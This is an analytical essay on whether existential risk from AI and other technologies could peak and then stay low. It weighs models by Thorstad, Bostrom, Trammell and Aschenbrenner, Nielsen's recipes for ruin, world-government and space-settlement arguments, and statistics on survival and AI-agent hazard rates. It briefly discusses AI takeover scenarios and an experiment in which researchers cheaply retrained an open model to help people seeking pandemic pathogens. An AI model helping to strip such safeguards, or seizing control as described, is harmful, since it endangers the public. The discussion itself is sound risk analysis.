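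The discounts for a low-risk future and a large population may also overlap. In the discussion that Mathers opened, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the chance of very large populations is far from negligible. Some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds, no clear group opposes this, and current low birth rates may not last because groups that have more children become a larger share of the population. Advanced AI that ended the time of perils could probably also help to create digital minds. If so, low risk and a large population would tend to occur together, and multiplying separate discounts for them would lower the estimated value too much.

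### Eighteen premises

One way to arrive at a credence is to break the argument into premises. In Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) does this for the AI version, in which aligned AI ends the danger and opens up a vast and valuable future. He finds 18 premises that the argument may need: six about high risk now, five about the fall in risk, five about the value of the future and two about the moral framework.

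The five premises about the fall are that aligned AI could solve the other existential risks, that it would remove the danger from misaligned AI, that it would stay aligned indefinitely, that bad actors would never control AI that simply follows its developers' aims, and that no unknown dangers remain.

Bernard concludes that a low credence in the whole argument seems reasonable, and that people who rely on it alone must accept letting probabilities below 1% drive their decisions. He doesn't estimate the individual premises, but a footnote works out what happens if all 18 are necessary, independent and equally likely:

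| Credence in each premise | All 18 premises | The five about the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00038% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 0.56% | 24% |
| 90% | 15% | 59% |

The footnote gives only the first two figures in the middle column, and the rest of the table follows from the same multiplication. The footnote also gives a figure for 25%, but it is a hundred times too high, and the correct figure is about 1 in 70 billion. The last column shows that the fall need not be improbable by itself. The probability drops below 1% mostly because the fall is combined with claims about today's risk, the value of the future and ethics.

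Bernard warns that these numbers "should mean little to you", because the premises are correlated and some may be unnecessary. For example, an AI that could solve the other existential risks would also be better placed to stop misaligned AI. Splitting a claim into many stages and giving each a moderate probability can make almost anything look unlikely, a mistake often called the multiple-stage fallacy.

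Correlation between the five premises about the fall can greatly raise the chance that all of them are true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI turns out to be both powerful and reliably aligned, and that each premise has a 95% chance of being true if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Each premise is then 50% likely, as in the first row of the table, but the chance that all five are true is 39% instead of 3.1%.

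Rethink Priorities presents the list as a brainstorming exercise and calls for more formal models. The list is more useful for identifying ways the argument could fail than for estimating how likely the argument is to hold. The requirement that AI stay aligned indefinitely is particularly hard to meet, because one lasting failure at any time would end the safe period.

### What a fall is worth to people alive today

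A later fall can also matter a lot to someone who cares only about people who already exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk from AI such people should accept for the sake of longer lives. The hazard that falls in this calculation is each person's own chance of dying.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

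(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. But if superintelligence only extends average remaining life from 40 years to 60, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to stop, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

A higher quality of life could partly make up for a smaller gain in lifespan. If life after superintelligence were twice as good as life now, the break-even risk in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%. Discounting the future at 3% a year lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 44% in the 1,400-year case, and from 33% to 15% in the 60-year case.

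The 97% comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. When Bostrom adds safety research that makes a later launch safer, the best choice is often to wait. The best delay is usually less than ten years, but it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

In Thorstad's model, a later fall in risk makes it more valuable to reduce the risk of the transition, while in Bostrom's it justifies accepting more of that risk, because forgoing the transition is also deadly. Both results follow from the high value of surviving into the safer period afterward.

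Bostrom's and Thorstad's calculations depend on different falls in risk. Bostrom's simple calculation puts all the danger from AI at the moment of launch. The table adds a constant existential hazard afterwards and compares how this affects the break-even risk in the 1,400-year case and the value of Thorstad's 10% cut in risk for a two-century perilous period.

| Existential hazard after the transition | The same risk per century | Value of Thorstad's 10% cut | Bostrom's break-even risk |
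|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% a year | 0.01% | 160 centuries | 97% |
| 0.001% a year | 0.1% | 16 centuries | 97% |
| 0.01% a year | 1% | 1.6 centuries | 97% |
| 0.1% a year | 9.5% | 0.19 centuries | 93% |
| 0.22% a year | 20% | 0.1 centuries | 88% |

In the last row, existential risk does not fall, but the break-even risk is still 88% because nearly all of the gain in life expectancy comes from stopping ageing. For people alive today, an existential hazard of 0.1% a year would lower the risk worth accepting by only about four percentage points. The same hazard would remove almost all of the long-term value in Thorstad's model.

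## What could bring the risk down and keep it down

In Thorstad's model, reducing today's risk has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low. People usually think risk is high now because new technologies can do more damage than old ones. That reason supports neither condition, because future technologies will probably be more powerful still, as Thorstad points out, which by itself suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs to identify a cause strong enough to reverse that trend.

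Pablo's *Duration of the time of perils* quotes a 2022 comment in which the researcher Carl Shulman gave seven such causes. They include detection and sterilisation cheap enough to stop biological threats, local factories that could restart after a disaster, space colonies, and aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI. Several deal with only one kind of danger. Because hazards add, the total can't fall below the largest one that remains. If there are five dangers of 4% a century each and four disappear, the total risk is still 4% a century.

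### Safety knowledge

Safety research makes each AI system less dangerous than it would otherwise be, but the hazard falls only while protection grows faster than danger. In Gan's model of the takeoff, the hazard would rise about 1,200-fold in 18 months without safety research. Research removes 8.3% of the hazard each month, but it would have to remove about a third each month for the hazard to end the period no higher than it began.

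The hazard can fall quickly if developers stop building stronger models. The models then get no more dangerous while safety knowledge keeps growing. If the hazard falls by 8.3% a month, it takes about four and a half years to drop a hundredfold. Much faster learning could also bring the hazard down quickly without a stop, perhaps with AI systems doing most of the research.

A hazard that keeps falling may still fall too slowly to leave any chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case in which protection improves on a fixed schedule while technology can speed up. Suppose protection grows as t², where t is time, and danger grows as √t. The hazard then shrinks as 1/t^1.5, and the total hazard over all time is finite. If faster progress makes danger grow as t^1.5, the hazard shrinks only as 1/√t. It still falls every year, but the total is infinite and the probability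 of survival tends to zero.

How low the hazard can go depends on how much of the danger research can remove. If the most it can remove is 99%, Ord's 10% risk from unaligned AI would fall to about 0.1% a century and stay there. The floor is the same if research could remove all of the danger but one developer in a hundred ignores it. Safety knowledge protects people only from systems whose makers use it, so a very low hazard also requires some way of dealing with developers who don't.

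### AI as the protector

Many writers expect AI itself to bring the risk down and keep it down. In one version, a single AI system, or the organisation that controls it, gains such a lead that nobody can challenge it. It then stops anyone from building a dangerous AI, releasing a pathogen or starting a nuclear war. Bostrom calls such a power a singleton. In another version, many aligned systems with different owners help defenders more than attackers. They might detect outbreaks early, repair insecure software and check that countries are keeping their agreements. Shulman suggests that AI police systems could enforce a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

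Either version could end the dangerous period within a few years of the first sufficiently capable systems. Wealth, better institutions or space settlement would probably take much longer to do so. For the risk to fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low, people must get control of these systems, keep it through every later generation, and prevent anyone else from undoing that control.

Keeping control is harder than it may sound. Suppose developers replace the protective systems once a year, and each replacement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going fatally wrong. The risk is then 9.5% a century. To lower it to 0.01% a century, the lowest post-peril risk in Thorstad's table, each replacement's chance of going fatally wrong would have to be about 1 in a million.

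A singleton would have an advantage here because it could stop upgrading once it was powerful enough. Where many systems compete, an owner that stops upgrading may fall behind, so owners are likely to keep replacing their systems. But a faulty upgrade to one system among many might do only limited damage, because the others could contain it.

Thorstad left the AI argument out of his 2022 paper, explaining in a footnote that it raises too many conceptual and empirical questions about AI to address in one paper. He returned to it in October 2025 in an interview for the podcast Into AI Safety. He said people tell him that if AI doesn't kill everyone, it will become so intelligent so quickly that it will guide humanity past every other risk. He replied that anyone who attributes such powers to AI has to explain where they come from, and that the explanation is always "a singularity story".

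He means the singularity hypothesis, which says that the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond that of humans. Thorstad has written a paper against the hypothesis, so he also rejects the claim that AI will end the time of perils.

His objection is strongest against the expectation of a singleton, a single AI that ends up in control. According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), that expectation rests partly on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself and each gain makes the next one easier. Without a leap of this kind, the leading developers might stay too close together for any of them to dominate the rest.

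An AI that helps to detect pandemics or monitor treaties needs a much smaller advantage. It has to be better than the people and systems it guards against, which it could be without runaway growth. In the interview, Thorstad treats the claim that AI will keep improving without accelerating as a separate one that needs its own discussion, so his objection does not rule out the version with many defensive systems. The main difficulty for that version is that other people might be able to undo the protection.

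### Dangerous knowledge from safe AI

The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks the world could become more dangerous even if every effort to align AI succeeds. In *ASI existential risk* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he argues that any AI able to understand nature deeply enough to produce great benefits will also uncover ways to do great harm. His historical example is quantum mechanics, which led to much of modern medicine, materials and computing, and also to nuclear weapons.

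Nielsen's greatest fear is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but mirror bacteria are a worrying candidate. These would be engineered organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. Some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise them and the bacteria could spread unchecked. In 2024, several researchers who had been working towards mirror life published a warning and gave up the work.

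An aligned AI might refuse to help someone who wanted such a recipe, but that person could use a different AI. Nielsen cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may also want systems without the usual restrictions. Nielsen adds that people can agree fairly easily on what it means to find out the truth, but will keep arguing about what an AI should refuse to do. He therefore expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than aligned ones.

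He also thinks that alignment research brings the danger closer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product. That success helped start a race towards superintelligence. On this view, research that makes AI more acceptable to customers and governments also attracts money to build stronger AI sooner.

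A recipe for ruin would create a state hazard, because the danger would last as long as people knew the recipe. If one person in a billion tried to use it each year, there would be about eight attempts a year. To keep the hazard near 0.01% a century, defences would have to stop all but one attempt in eight million.

One reply Nielsen considers is that institutions adapt, as they did when governments agreed to protect the ozone layer and to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A person living in 5000 BCE might have expected widespread destruction if individuals ever became a thousand times as destructive, but people developed the rule of law and other ways of living together safely. Nielsen agrees that solving problems as they arise has mostly worked and will keep working in the short term, but he doubts it will work if AI produces new dangers faster than institutions can respond. Experts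 can also miss a sudden change. Admiral William Leahy, then the top US military officer, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives.

Another reply is that defenders will have powerful AI too. Nielsen answers that defence may not be as cheap as attack. Anyone can start a fire for free. People have practised fire protection for thousands of years, yet in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on it and still suffered $55 billion in losses.

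Nielsen's earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), gives this reply more support. He notes that whether a technology is a recipe for ruin depends on what surrounds it. A pathogen that would devastate one population may hardly affect another that is immune. The order of discovery matters too. Long-range missiles, for example, are less dangerous if a working missile shield comes first. AI could therefore lower the risk if people used it to build defences before others found the weapons. But Nielsen warns that some recipes might have no defence, in which case the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

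The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replies that if a single AI is going to take control of the world, aligning it is the goal after all, because such a singleton could prevent anyone from using a recipe for ruin. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only one part of making AI safe, and that companies will pay for it anyway. He thinks alignment work has probably made a singleton less likely while bringing it closer, and he calls the issue very complicated.

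Nielsen's objection is a good reason to think that alignment alone would not end the time of perils. It is less clear that speeding up discovery raises the total risk. If scientists would have found a given recipe anyway, AI brings the danger forward, and the total risk grows mainly if defences and laws take a fixed number of years to prepare. Laws and treaties often take years. Nielsen also points out that people might never have found some recipes without superintelligence. In those cases, AI would clearly add to the total.

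Whether the risk can stay low depends largely on whether recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen thinks they probably do, but an acquaintance he greatly respects finds it extremely unlikely, and neither can prove their view. If none exist, a world with many aligned AI systems might stay safe. If cheap ones with no defence exist, the risk can stay low only if someone very tightly controls access to advanced technology. A government or company with that much control could become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

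### Wealth

The existential risk Kuznets curve, in which the hazard rises and then falls as the world gets richer, goes back to a model by Aschenbrenner (2020). In it, the hazard is

hazard = constant × C^ε / H^β

where C is what the economy produces for people to consume, H is what it produces for safety, and ε and β set how strongly each affects the danger. Society decides how many workers and scientists to put into each.

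As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, and they have more to lose in an existential catastrophe. A sensible society therefore moves more of its effort into safety. If consumption does not raise the hazard much faster than safety lowers it, the hazard eventually falls exponentially towards zero, and humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, but he doubts that consumption is the main danger. People who think existential risk is high worry mostly about AI and engineered pandemics, which depend more on technology than on consumption. Replacing consumption with technology in the formula isn't a simple fix, because better technology also helps the part of the economy that produces safety.

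Safety technology can be dangerous too. Adding more people to the effort can't stop a large asteroid unless they have a way to deflect it, but deflection technology could also be used to push an asteroid towards the Earth. Ord and others think that developing this technology would be a bad idea for this reason.

Thorstad also doubts that societies will spend the right amount on safety. Protection from extinction benefits everyone, so each country would prefer that others pay for it. Much of the benefit goes to people in the distant future, who can't vote.

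Trammell and Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model with technology as the source of danger. Technology A sets the most that people could consume, and a policy choice x, between 0 and 1, is the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky product. The hazard is

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, the share consumed halves and the hazard falls to half of what it was. Society can therefore become safer without becoming poorer, as long as β is larger than α. If it isn't, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls towards zero.

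Whether society does become safe depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma), and the simulation uses 1.5, a common estimate. The table keeps the simulation's other settings and works out the long-run result for two lower values as well:

| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
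|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of what it was | Settles at 0.5% a year | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | Falls as 1/t | 0 |
| 1.5 | 35% | Falls by about 0.4% a year | 65% |

The policymaker in this model doesn't need to care much about the distant future. The simulation discounts future welfare by 2% a year, and society still chooses to become safe if γ is above 1.

The hazard falls slowly, though. With the simulation's settings, it peaks at about 0.18% a year some 25 years from now, then takes about 650 more years to drop to 0.01% a year and about 1,200 to drop to 0.001%. This is a long period of danger by Thorstad's standards, but his model assumes the risk stays at its peak until it suddenly drops. In the simulation, the risk keeps shrinking after the peak, and the total is finite. A 10% cut in the risk of the next hundred years would raise the chance of surviving all human-made dangers by about one percentage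 point. If only natural hazards remained after that, at their upper estimate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the cut would be worth more than 80 centuries.

Faster technological growth would bring the hazard down sooner. In the long run, the hazard falls at a rate proportional to the growth rate of technology, which is 2% a year in the simulation. If AI raised growth to 20% a year, the hazard would eventually fall by about 4% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also work out a more modest case, in which technology jumps ahead by ten years. The jump raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points because society skips ten dangerous years. These gains depend on the danger coming from the level of technology rather than the speed of progress, and on safety policy keeping up.

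The new version answers Thorstad's doubt about what drives the risk. It doesn't fully answer the asteroid example, because it assumes that people can always buy more safety by giving up enough consumption, which might not be true of some dangers. Nobody has measured β for AI.

The model also depends on society spending enormous sums on safety. A century after the peak, people in the simulation give up about 70% of what they could consume. Jacob Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, estimates that funding for AI safety was about $180 million in 2024, about three quarters of it from one foundation, while private investment in AI was $150 billion. His count probably leaves out much of the safety work inside AI companies, but the gap is still very large. In the simulation, spending nothing on safety is the right choice until the hazard peaks, so low spending today doesn't contradict the model,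 though it leaves the model's main prediction about spending untested.

Rivalry could keep the risk from falling, because wealth lets countries spend more on weapons as well as on safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the original model from 2019, argues that countries will spend money on war and dangerous technology for as long as they fear defeat by a rival, however rich they become.

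Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce the benefits of growth or even reverse them, but they argue that it would have to be bad enough for long enough to outweigh the extra safety that wealth encourages. In the abstract of a newer version of their paper, from December 2025, they write that technological development can lower risk indirectly by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making society willing to pay more for safety. If any risky technology already exists, they write, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

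### Wisdom and world government

Sagan thought that humanity was in danger because it had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single agent that is still very young and could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity as it matures. Humanity might become more patient even if the average person did not, because institutions can have qualities their members lack.

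Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large fall in risk, and tests two of the virtues. Unity would help because each government now has reason to count only the benefits to its own citizens, so a country with 5% of the world's people ignores 95% of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe. Uniting the world would therefore make prevention at most 20 times as important to whoever governs, which Thorstad considers far too little. If the risk fell by the same factor, from 20% a century to 1%, a 10% cut in today's risk would be worth no more than 1.6 centuries in his table.

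Efforts to make governments more patient have similar limits. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and citizens' assemblies can do the same. These have helped with problems such as climate change. But Thorstad expects voters to reject any system that gives the future much more weight than they do, and the reforms would have to get people to accept large sacrifices for the distant future.

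In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper for Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler (2025) reply that Thorstad has overlooked the main benefit of unity. They discuss global institutions, in the form of a world state or a looser union like the EU, that could settle disputes and greatly reduce the chance of war. Such a system would lower risk mainly by removing states' reasons to endanger one another, whether or not its leaders cared much about extinction.

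The most obvious danger a world system would reduce is war between great powers. Rivalry is also dangerous in peacetime. The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and an accident released anthrax spores in 1979. For AI, Jebari and Adler expect a world system to weaken the arms race and make it easier to agree on global rules. It would also build trust. Sagan argued that an asteroid deflection system would increase the danger if countries couldn't trust one another, so the same technology could become safer under better institutions.

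A calculation from Gan's work supports their reply. When the three racing AI companies in Gan's model accept the limit that is best for them jointly, the cumulative hazard falls more than thirtyfold. The size of the fall comes from Gan's assumptions about safety research, but the result shows that cooperation can reduce risk by a factor larger than the number of cooperating parties.

Several theories of international relations predict that a world system will emerge. Some realists, who think that states mainly seek security, argued after 1945 that nuclear weapons would force states to accept a common authority because even a small state could now destroy a large one. The political scientist Daniel Deudney prefers a system in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use such weapons. Alexander Wendt expects a world state because, he argues, people and nations want others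 to recognise them as equals, and only a world state could guarantee this. He guesses it will take about 200 years. Liberal theorists expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war is practically impossible.

The realist John Mearsheimer disagrees. He argues that international institutions serve the interests of powerful states and can't overcome their rivalry, and that oceans make it too hard for any one state to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler leave the first point for the liberal theorists to answer. They reply to the second point that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, drones and cyberattacks have made distance matter less.

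They also expect the system to emerge within centuries rather than millennia, because global institutions have multiplied and trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. This is fairly weak evidence, since states can trade heavily and sign many treaties while keeping their armies and rivalries.

A system that takes 200 years to form would come far too late for a peak in AI risk that lasts years or decades. The AI transition would need narrower institutions sooner, such as an enforceable agreement among the few countries and companies able to build the most advanced AI.

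A world system might be more useful for keeping risk low afterwards. Jebari and Adler claim only that the following centuries and "perhaps" millennia are likely to be survivable, not that safety would last a billion years. Suppose the system forms after two centuries at 20% risk and then provides 30 safe centuries. A 10% cut in today's risk would be worth about half a century, which is five times its value if risk never fell but far from astronomical. For the value to be astronomical, the system would have to last much longer or give people time to find a more permanent solution, which Jebari and Adler think it could do.

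Their paper covers only extinction. A world state that became a tyranny could keep its people alive while destroying most of humanity's potential, and no outside power would remain to oppose it. Deudney's proposal for separate authorities would reduce this danger but might also slow the system's response to new threats.

### Space settlement

A catastrophe on one planet can't end humanity if people also live on others. Sagan concluded that every surviving civilisation must become spacefaring for the practical purpose of "staying alive". The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settling space is humanity's only realistic way to survive in the long term.

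Space settlement would protect people very well against natural disasters, since two planets are extremely unlikely to suffer large asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions at about the same time. But as Thorstad notes, natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate. Even if settlement also removed the entire risk from climate change, which Ord puts at 1 in 1,000, more than 99% of the total would remain.

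Most of that remaining risk comes from AI and engineered pandemics, which could spread between planets. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that could take over the Earth but not defeat a few settlers on Mars. People who released a deadly pathogen on purpose might also be able to send it to other planets.

Extra settlements help only against disasters that strike each one separately. Suppose each of five planets has a 10% chance per century of a local disaster that kills everyone on it. The chance that all five have such a disaster in the same century is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 0.5% chance per century of a disaster that reaches every planet, the total risk is about 0.5%, and a hundred more planets would barely reduce it.

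Distance between settlements would eventually give some protection. If nothing can travel faster than light, settlements around far-apart stars might have years to prepare for a danger spreading from elsewhere. Thorstad expects settling other stars to take many millennia, too long to end the present period of danger. A superintelligent AI could perhaps speed up settlement, but by then humanity would already have survived the transition to superintelligence. Ćirković's argument is therefore more relevant to keeping humanity safe in the far future.

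Deudney, among others, has argued that space settlement could also increase existential risk, for example by contributing to military conflict. Jebari and Adler report that he expects his proposal for controlling weapons on Earth to be stable at least as long as Earth is the only geopolitical actor. Independent settlements could therefore weaken one of the institutions that had kept the risk low.

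## Why survival alone cannot show that the peak has passed

Ten years without a catastrophe after the arrival of very powerful AI would not show that the risk had peaked. Even if the hazard stayed constant at 2% a year, a world would have an 82% chance of getting through its first decade. Many people would still conclude that the worst was over and that safety research, wealth or better institutions had worked.

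### What a quiet record rules out

Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has gone well for every patient so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that if none of n patients has had a particular complication, and n is above 30, surgeons take about 3/n as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death therefore can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

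The same rule applies to a hazard rate. At a constant hazard h, the chance of surviving T years is exp(−hT), which falls to 5% when hT reaches ln 20, or about 3. If the hazard were above 3/T, the chance of surviving T years would have been less than 5%.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest constant hazard consistent with them, at the 95% level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% a year |
| 81 | 3.7% a year |
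| 300 | 1% a year |
| 3,000 | 0.1% a year |
| 30,000 | 0.01% a year |

The last row is roughly 1% a century, which is still too high for reducing today's risk to have enormous value in Thorstad's model. Confirming even that level from survival alone would take six times as long as recorded history. A hospital can lower its limit faster by treating more patients, but we have only one civilisation to observe.

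The figure 3/T is an upper limit, not a best guess. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule of three can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate may lead to bad results in later decisions. For example, a planner who took 30% a year as the estimate after ten quiet years would expect only a 5% chance of surviving the next ten, and might accept almost any gamble to escape that risk.

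The article advises starting from everything already known about the danger. Without such knowledge, even starting points that look neutral give different answers. After ten years without a disaster, someone who began by treating all hazard rates as equally likely should expect a hazard of 10% a year. Someone who began with the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, should expect 5%.

A quiet decade does little to settle a disagreement about the size of the hazard. If one person thinks it is 0.1% a year and another thinks it is 2%, they put the chance of a quiet decade at 99% and 82% respectively, so a quiet decade favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.2. That moves even odds to about 55:45. It would take 158 quiet years to favour the lower figure by a factor of 20.

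All of this assumes a constant hazard, but the question about AI is whether the hazard has fallen. A quiet record may not help answer it at all, because the chance of surviving a period depends only on the cumulative hazard. For example, over ten years the hazard could stay at 2% a year, fall steadily from 4% to zero, or climb steadily from zero to 4%. The cumulative hazard is 0.2 in all three cases, so the chance of a quiet decade is 82% in each. Surviving the decade therefore does not shift the odds between them, even though the hazard ends at zero in the second case and at its highest level in the third.

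Gan's full-speed AI takeoff is a steep version of the third world. Of the worlds that reach month 15 without a catastrophe, 65% have one in the next three months.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Nuclear weapons are the best-known test of this reasoning. By 2026, 81 years had passed since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki without another nuclear attack. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a constant hazard of up to 3.7% a year, though many people take it as evidence that deterrence works.

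The engineer Martin Hellman illustrates how wide that range is. If deterrence failed at a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, about the risk of an extinction-level asteroid, the danger would be acceptable. At 1% a year, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war in an 85-year lifetime. The two rates differ by a factor of a million, but 81 years without a nuclear war are only about 2.2 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one.

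Estimates of the hazard therefore have to draw on other evidence. Rethink Priorities combined history with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate the risk at about 1.1% a year for any nuclear war, and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. At 1.1% a year, the chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war is 41%, so going that long without one is not very surprising.

A record can contain many events and still be too short to show a change. Aaron Clauset of the University of Colorado Boulder studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to see whether the "long peace" since the Second World War marks a real break with the past. He compared the record with a model in which nothing about the frequency or size of wars had changed. His university (2018) reported that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Clauset likened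 this to tossing a coin and asking how long a run with few heads must continue before it looks unusual.

He told Nautilus, a science magazine, that the figure comes only from the number and size of wars. A model that also included who fought, where and why might need fewer years to detect a change. This is a reason to study the causes of peace directly. It also means that Clauset's result does not show that the peace is an accident, because the change may be real but too recent to show up in the counts.

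### When the dangerous worlds drop out

The expected hazard can fall steeply during a quiet period even if the actual hazard never changes. Suppose the hazard is permanently either 5% or 0.1% a year, and the two are equally likely. The expected hazard is then their average, 2.55% a year.

If there were 1,000 such worlds, 500 of each kind, about 476 of the safer worlds but only 41 of the dangerous ones would remain after 50 years. Someone in a surviving world would have an 8% chance of being in a dangerous one, and should expect a hazard of about 0.5% a year.

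| Years survived | Chance that this is the dangerous world | Expected hazard, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.55 |
| 10 | 38% | 1.96 |
| 25 | 23% | 1.21 |
| 50 | 8% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.14 |

No peak has passed in either kind of world, even though the last column looks like the end of a time of perils. The hazard was always 0.1% in the safer kind and is still 5% in the dangerous kind. After 50 years, the dangerous kind has only an 8% probability, but it accounts for about four fifths of the expected hazard.

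This is a selection effect among survivors, which also makes a batch of hard drives more reliable as the defective ones fail. James Vaupel and co-authors analysed it for human populations in 1979. Frailer people tend to die earlier, so a group's death rate rises more slowly with age than the risk to any one member.

Selection can't bring the expected hazard below the lowest hazard considered possible at the start, which in this example is 0.1% a year. If the possible hazards extend down to zero, the expected hazard can keep falling, but perhaps too slowly to avoid eventual catastrophe. If they follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2% a year, the expected hazard after t years is 1/(50 + t), which is 1% after 50 years and 0.5% after 150. Catastrophe is still certain in the end, as it was when the hazard fell as 1/t in the first section.

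### The same problem in AI agents

Researchers have recently disagreed about a falling hazard in AI agents. They have data on tens of thousands of attempts from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It times how long people need for each of its tasks, mostly in software, and records how often AI agents succeed. Agents succeed less often at longer tasks, and the question is how quickly their success rate drops as task length increases.

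Ord's 2025 half-life model assumes a constant hazard, which would make sense if a long task were a series of small ones and failing any of them meant failing the whole. But people did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord noted in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a mixture of people with different abilities could explain this even if each person had a constant hazard. He added in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the results for AI.

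Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves to the data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every AI model, which suggests that the hazard falls as a task goes on. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the task length doubles, and at 0.37 it drops by about a third. Hamilton cautioned that METR's longer tasks are also harder, so the data can't separate the effects of time and difficulty. METR's own type of curve fitted about as well.

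In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard because the shape parameter was clearly below 1 for every model.

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind can't show a falling hazard. Each task has only one length, so the long and short ends of the curve come from different tasks. If tasks vary in difficulty, a constant hazard within every task can still produce a curve with a shape below 1. Zhao simulated this case and got a fitted shape of 0.53, lower than the typical 0.6 that Ord had reported for AI agents. Even a hazard that rises during each task can produce such a curve.

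Running the same task repeatedly helps to separate these possibilities. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at tasks of a certain length. If every task is equally hard, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. So the more often runs of the same task agree, the more the tasks differ in difficulty.

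Zhao turns this into a measurement of the hazard's shape. Two runs of a task face twice the cumulative hazard of one run. With a constant hazard, a single run would face that much in a task twice as long. In general, if the Weibull shape within a task is k,

chance that two runs both succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t

The multiplier is 4 if k is 0.5, 2 if k is 1 and about 1.4 if k is 2. Comparing the two success curves therefore gives k, provided the runs are independent and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

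When Zhao applied the method to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave evidence of a falling hazard. For several leading models, including o3 and GPT-5, the results suggested a rising one.

That reading also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step chain. A second model showed a larger gap. Most of the effect in Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

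The assumption can therefore fail in a way that makes the hazard seem to rise during a task when the longer task was harder from the start. Researchers usually can't detect this from success or failure at the end of each task, however many times an agent repeats it. They need to record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints along the way.

These difficulties are serious even for a field that can repeat its experiments as often as funding allows. Nobody can rerun the AI transition to see whether it would go the same way again. The nearest thing to checkpoints would be incidents and test results from before any catastrophe.

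### Histories that leave nobody to observe them

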